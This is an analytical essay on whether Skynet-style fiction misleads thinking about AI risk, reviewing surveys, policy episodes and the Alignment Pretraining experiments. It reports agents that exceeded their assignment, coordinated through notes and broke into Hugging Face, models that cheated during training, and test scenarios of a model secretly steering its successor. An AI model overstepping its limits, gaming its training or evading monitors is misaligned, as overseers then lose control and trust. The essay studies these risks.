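The idea of a malicious machine is somewhat less misleading than it was in 2019. At that time, a critic could reply that machines make errors and do not turn against people, and the Uber crash was an error of that kind. The July agents knowingly went beyond their assignment, which is more than an error, although nothing suggests that they hated anyone.

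The idea of a sudden awakening is still misleading. Nothing happened to the agents on "Skynet Day", the date when much of the world read the news. The attack had taken place more than a week earlier. OpenAI's models had been leaving one another notes since May, so anyone waiting for a sudden awakening would have missed two months of warnings.

The image of a single machine with a body is now more misleading, because the attack involved about 700 agents and none was physical. Even the worldwide networks in "Dial F for Frankenstein" and the Terminator films, where the network is called Skynet, each act as one mind, whereas a few of the July agents refused to join the attack. This matters for oversight because a supervisor may find nothing alarming in any one agent's work and still miss what the group is doing.

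People still wrongly assume that someone programmed the bad behaviour. Marks wrote that HAL "was programmed to prioritize" the mission over the astronauts, which implies that a programmer could find that priority and change it. OpenAI's engineers had no such line of code to correct. They could change a model's written instructions, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already failed to follow the instructions they were given.

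### Whether the comparisons help or mislead

Brooks includes "Hollywood scenarios" among seven common errors in predictions about AI. He rejects the idea of a sudden takeover that catches everyone unprepared, as Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017) reports. According to Inverse, he complains that films put one extraordinary machine into a world otherwise like today's. His example, borrowed from the economist Tim Harford, is the detective in *Blade Runner*, who uses a payphone to ask out an artificial woman so lifelike that only special equipment can tell her from a human. Brooks thinks the rest of the world will have changed by the time such a machine exists.

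*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, makes a similar case. According to a reader's summary on the forum Tildes, Lee's first point is that stories leave out the months or years of work it takes to make an invention function. People who expect an AI to become superintelligent within hours also overlook this work, since each new version of a leading model takes a long time to produce.

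The July incident partly supports Brooks and Lee, since smaller incidents came first and gave OpenAI a chance to prepare. But the company's staff misjudged those earlier incidents, so gradual progress does not guarantee that people will be ready. Brooks also expected AI to spread slowly where it depends on new equipment, and in 2017 he still saw factories using software from 1990. His expectation may still hold for robots and cars, but chatbots need no new equipment. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the world's population in three years, according to a Stanford study cited by WTOP News.

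Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the use of fiction as evidence on either side. *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs that burn for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a real atomic bomb. It would have been a serious mistake for Roosevelt to dismiss their letter because a novelist had already described something similar.

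The example of Wells is a good reply to anyone who rejects a warning just because it sounds like a film. A commentator in Fortune (2026) recalls that "science fiction" was the standard response to a decade of warnings about AI. By the same reasoning, people should not treat the July break-in as proof that Skynet is coming. Fiction may still explain where a belief came from. Someone who expects AI to wake up one day, and finds that *Terminator* is their only reason, should hold that belief less firmly, though it could still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares's own prediction has to rest on their other arguments, because the example of Wells does not support it.

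Literary scholars often defend the stories on different grounds. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, describes their usual view before disputing it. On this view, stories let the public examine unfamiliar risks, discard unfounded fears, and consider fears that at first seem absurd. For example, Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and it helped him see what such a reaction could lead to.

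Walton doubts that fiction about AI does this job well. Most writers still ask whether a machine can feel or rebel, and few write about training data, objectives or statistics. Even Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018) is mainly about a justified revolt by robots. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open the "black box" of an artificial girl's mind, but Klara can explain her thoughts to the reader, so she is opaque only in the way a person is. Walton argues that the image of an uprising hides harms with no human equivalent, such as automated decisions that put some groups at a disadvantage.

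Some stories anticipated AI more accurately, including a few that are decades old. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) scored works by how well they anticipated the way developers build and use AI. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer becomes conscious when it has more components than a human brain has neurons, which is the familiar distortion. But it then learns what is funny from two people who separately grade batches of jokes, much as developers now train chatbots on people's preferences. In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a program learns from past emails which wording gets the reply a sender wants, and later gathers computing power and influence to protect its own future.

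*Avogadro Corp* covers premises 1 and 2 better than *Terminator* does, and without a robot, but far fewer people know it. A journalist can write "Skynet" in a headline and rely on readers to understand. Explaining Hertling's plot takes a paragraph, and it might be just as easy to explain the actual system.

### "Feral" technology

In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez propose an image from farming instead. They use "feral" for something that was once tame but slipped out of control and became "worse than wild". Their example is goats that people brought to islands, where the animals escaped and destroyed the vegetation.

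They also apply the word to whole technologies. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, but within decades reformers such as Martin Luther were using the press to print cheap pamphlets, and the religious changes that followed contributed to political revolt. Rulers later regained control of some printing, as when James I commissioned an official English Bible. The telegraph helped international finance grow, and with it cycles of speculation and collapse.

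The goats have none of the four misleading features: they bear no malice, they do not suddenly awaken, there are many of them, and nobody wrote their behaviour. A goat does more damage on an island than on a farm because there are no fences, even though its appetite is the same. Distribution shift works in a similar way. The comparison also includes the people who brought the goats, whereas the owners of a machine that suddenly wakes up can look like bystanders.

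The comparison to feral goats fits less well in other ways. OpenAI's models were never quite tame, because they had already cheated during training. Feral goats can live without people, while the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when the company stopped them. The comparison also leaves out premise 3, since farmers understand goats quite well. The printing press is a weaker comparison still, because people wrote every pamphlet and no press chose a target. Using one word for the press and the agents hides the difference between a tool whose users surprise its inventor and an agent that takes surprising actions itself.

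Ravetz and colleagues warn that attempts to control a feral technology can make it more dangerous, because a hurried fix may make the behaviour harder to see. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can have this effect. They recommend taking weak signals seriously, listening to critics, and choosing measures that people can monitor and reverse. Their warning applies mainly to controls that change what a model learns, since a measure such as cutting a test network off from the internet does not teach a model to hide anything.

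## What the science-fiction framing does to opinion, policy and the systems themselves

An inaccurate comparison with Skynet does harm only if it changes what people think or do. Many people assume that the Terminator films have this effect. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, is struck by "how much the Terminator films influence debate" about them, in a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research centre. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons if the films had never been made. Researchers have tested parts of this claim on the public and found little support for it. The evidence about governments is mostly anecdotal. Newer evidence concerns AI systems themselves, which learn from text that includes these stories.

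### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) used more than 3 million New York Times articles, published from 1986 to mid-2016, as its record of public debate. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to read each one. The readers marked whether the paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes and fears it expressed. One of the fears was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, and the paper gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples.

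By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that expressed this fear was more than three times its level in the 1980s. Optimistic articles remained two to three times as common as pessimistic ones.

The trend in the fear is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and the researchers counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs marked as being about another topic, military uses of AI, about 19% were not. At the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. But Fast and Horvitz also found that posts expressing the fear rose on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

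The timing gives little support to the idea that fiction drove the fear. "Science fiction" was most strongly associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, while the fear of losing control grew most in the later years, when learned systems were improving quickly and people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were issuing warnings. This evidence is rough because a topic keyword misses passing references to films. The articles also don't show what readers believed, and they stop six years before ChatGPT.

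### What people say when someone asks them

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI responded to eight statements about what it might do. The researchers called one statement "Uprising", but respondents saw only the sentence "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us."

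Some 44% of people had come across this idea before. It concerned 45% and excited 7%, while 30% thought it was likely to come true and 16% thought it was unlikely. More people (51%) were concerned that they would come to rely too much on machines and that machines would replace people in jobs and relationships. The "Uprising" sentence doesn't mention robots, rebellion or harm, so we can't tell from its results how many people expected anything like Skynet.

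Before they saw the statements, 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 (about 2%) mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues thought this number too small to support a conclusion, and people can pick up an idea from a film and forget where they got it. The researchers were surprised that people with less education and lower incomes were less likely than others to have heard the "Uprising" idea (39% against 47%), given that British tabloids often illustrate articles about AI with a picture of the Terminator.

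Americans mostly choose friendlier comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 people a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" during twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They removed answers that a chatbot had probably written and sorted most of the remaining 11,790 into 20 groups. The largest were tools and brains (10% each), followed by search engines (9%). Robots, including the Terminator but also "a robot that tries to think", made up 8%, and genies and other magical figures 4%.

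The researchers used language models to score how warm each comparison was and whether it treated AI as human. The average comparison was warm in every group except the one likening AI to a thief, which made up 0.5% of answers. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and the share of human-like comparisons by 34%, as more people likened AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. If a popular image of AI misled Americans in those years, it was at least as likely to be the helpful friend as the killer. The image of a helpful friend could also weaken oversight by encouraging automation bias.

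However, Cheng and colleagues asked people how AI works, not what it might do in the future. Someone can compare a chatbot to an assistant and still fear what later systems will do. Their survey also ended almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Polls taken since the break-in have found widespread concern about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. About eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

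These figures measure different things. The 80% doesn't measure how many Americans expect to lose control of AI, because a person who thinks loss of control is very unlikely may still want the government to prevent it.

The polls also can't separate the influence of films from that of the news, since respondents had spent the summer reading about agents that had actually escaped from a test. One of the people interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. In both the Quinnipiac and the CBS surveys, people were more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting alone, as it does in the usual Skynet story.

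### Whether "killer robots" frightens people

Surveys can't show whether films cause fear, because people who already distrust technology may choose to watch films about it going wrong. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied this question in an experiment published in 2018 and summarised in their article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

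Young and Carpenter tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got this question before the questions about the weapons, to bring those stories to mind, and the other half got it afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

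The keenest viewers of science fiction, however, were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The effect of this reminder is the better evidence that fiction influences their views, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched.

The lack of an effect on everyone else contradicts the common claim, but it leaves room for a small one. Suppose opinion is evenly divided and each half of the sample has 500 people. By the usual statistical standard, the two halves must then differ by at least

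1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.062

or about six percentage points, before anyone can rule out chance. An effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment also could not settle Scharre's question. It compared people who had just been reminded of films with people who had not, but nearly all of them had lived for years in a country where *The Terminator* was famous. If the film had shifted everyone's opinion long before the survey, both groups would have shifted equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

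The political scientist Michael Horowitz reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), however, that support for these weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. An argument about the weapons' purpose seems to sway people more than a frightening name does. When Young and Carpenter let respondents explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

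### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Another common complaint is that dramatic stories draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as the health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought popular culture distracts the public from what current systems can do.

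Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

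The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose slightly. People in all groups considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

The second experiment produced one contrary result, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce three or four false positives even if none were true. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

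This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that people who read about catastrophe stop caring about bias. It is not direct evidence about fiction, because the participants read headlines in the style of the New York Times, and only once. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

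Institutions may also behave differently from individuals. A reader can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a regulator has a limited number of inspectors, so assigning more to one danger leaves fewer for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

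Critics who blame talk of catastrophe for the neglect of present harms would need evidence that one caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that such talk increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from those harms. It suggests more simply that ChatGPT brought in the money, and that the faster development then made more people worry about catastrophe. If so, hype and fear would have risen together even if no article or film had mentioned extinction.

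Some stories may even help people think of more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the harms that three groups of people named. One group read speculative stories, another also discussed them, and the third was a control group. In the control group, 79% of the harms fell into just three of 17 categories: worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy. The researchers measured the variety of answers by their entropy,

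H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. If people spread their answers evenly over n categories, H is log₂ n, so 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same variety. The entropy was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for the readers and 3.70 for those who also discussed the stories. That corresponds to about 5, 8 and 13 categories.

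That would help a planner who has to list what might go wrong, although a longer list is not always more accurate, and part of the gain came from the discussion. These stories were also about health care, whereas a film about a war with robots would probably not have reminded anyone that a patient might lose a service.

### Films in the White House and a campaign against weapons

Politicians mention films so often that a mention alone is weak evidence of influence. A film influenced a decision only if the officials would otherwise have decided differently, or later.

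The best-known case is probably Ronald Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in his book *Dark Territory*. Reagan saw the film in June 1983 and, a few days later, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in could happen. The general investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

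The film appears to have influenced policy, because President Reagan's question set off the review. He asked about the break-in, the most realistic part of the plot, and the directive dealt with computer security, not with machines that start wars by themselves. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about insecure military computers since 1967, so the film brought an expert's warning to a president who could act on it.

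The evidence is weaker in a more recent case, Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Before signing it, Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. But Biden's staff had been working on AI policy since before the film came out. Nobody has pointed to a part of the order that would have been different without the film, so it appears not to have affected the order.

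The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, put a fictional image in its name. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed campaign events. Her other work suggests that the name has had a limited effect. In a survey she reports, Americans' support for a ban campaign was the same whether she used that name or a neutral description. Carpenter says the name did seem to affect media coverage. She concludes that the campaigners were responding to an existing public fear rather than creating one.

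In the blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter says that journalists and independent bloggers supplied most of the comparisons with science fiction, rather than the organisations in the campaign. She also suggests that people in policy meetings joke about science fiction to ease tension in heated arguments. Such jokes may make a meeting easier without changing its outcome. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of borrowing from pop culture to scare people. A government could use this accusation to dismiss an objection without answering it.

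British legislators have tried to resist exaggerated images of AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", as Cave and colleagues report. In 2024 another Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still accepted that a catastrophe was possible. Hoes and Gilardi did not study policymakers, so their work does not test the committee's warning about distraction.

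### Stories in the training data

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text that includes novels, reviews of films about AIs such as HAL and Skynet, and warnings about AI. When a developer later tells it to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on how AI systems usually behave in that text. Researchers worry that descriptions of misbehaving AI could therefore make real systems more likely to misbehave, an effect they call *self-fulfilling misalignment*. The model would not have to become conscious or malicious for this to happen, because it would only be continuing a familiar pattern.

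In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained the first on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For the second, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, including negative mentions of characters such as HAL, and replaced the removed text, about 9% of the material, with more text of other kinds. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% computer-written documents, including news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots. AI systems faced with a difficult choice misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

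The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

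| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced bad choices on both sets, so something in that material was making them more common. Adding stories of misbehaving AI had a small effect on choices in the situations they covered and none in new ones. Adding stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new situations.

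A model choosing at random between two actions would pick the bad one half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% are weak evidence that a model had learned to favour misbehaviour. The 9% rate is much harder to explain by guessing. These experiments therefore give stronger support to the theory's claim that good examples in the training data improve behaviour than to its claim that bad examples corrupt it.

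Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples 9%. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. But when they added such stories only near the end of pre-training, some of the harm lasted.

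The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, factual as well as fictional, so the main comparison can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from fiction such as *The Terminator*. A model trained on little text about AI may also respond differently just because it has less information about the situations in the test.

There are also reasons to doubt that the results apply to the leading models of 2026:

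- Xiaomi's larger MiMo model has about 150 times as many parameters and learned from about 55 times as much text.
- Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on tasks, which is where OpenAI's models learned much of their cheating.
- Training was so expensive that they made only one copy of each model, so they could not measure how much the results depend on the random seed.
- The models picked one of two written answers. An agent that works for hours with real tools gets no such list, and it may do something that it would reject on a questionnaire.

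Tice and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also found that their good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that early versions of the model sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios that its own researchers had written for an experiment on deceptive AI, including the name of a made-up food company. Transcripts of the experiment had got into the training data. This shows that a model can present fiction about AI as fact about itself, though the fiction in this case came from safety research rather than popular science fiction.

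If the results hold for larger models, developers need not remove every story about a rebellious robot from the training data. Filtering lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points on the first set of questions, while adding good examples without removing the old stories lowered it by 36. The additions also lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. Developers may still want to remove some factual material, such as detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use it to work out when someone is watching.
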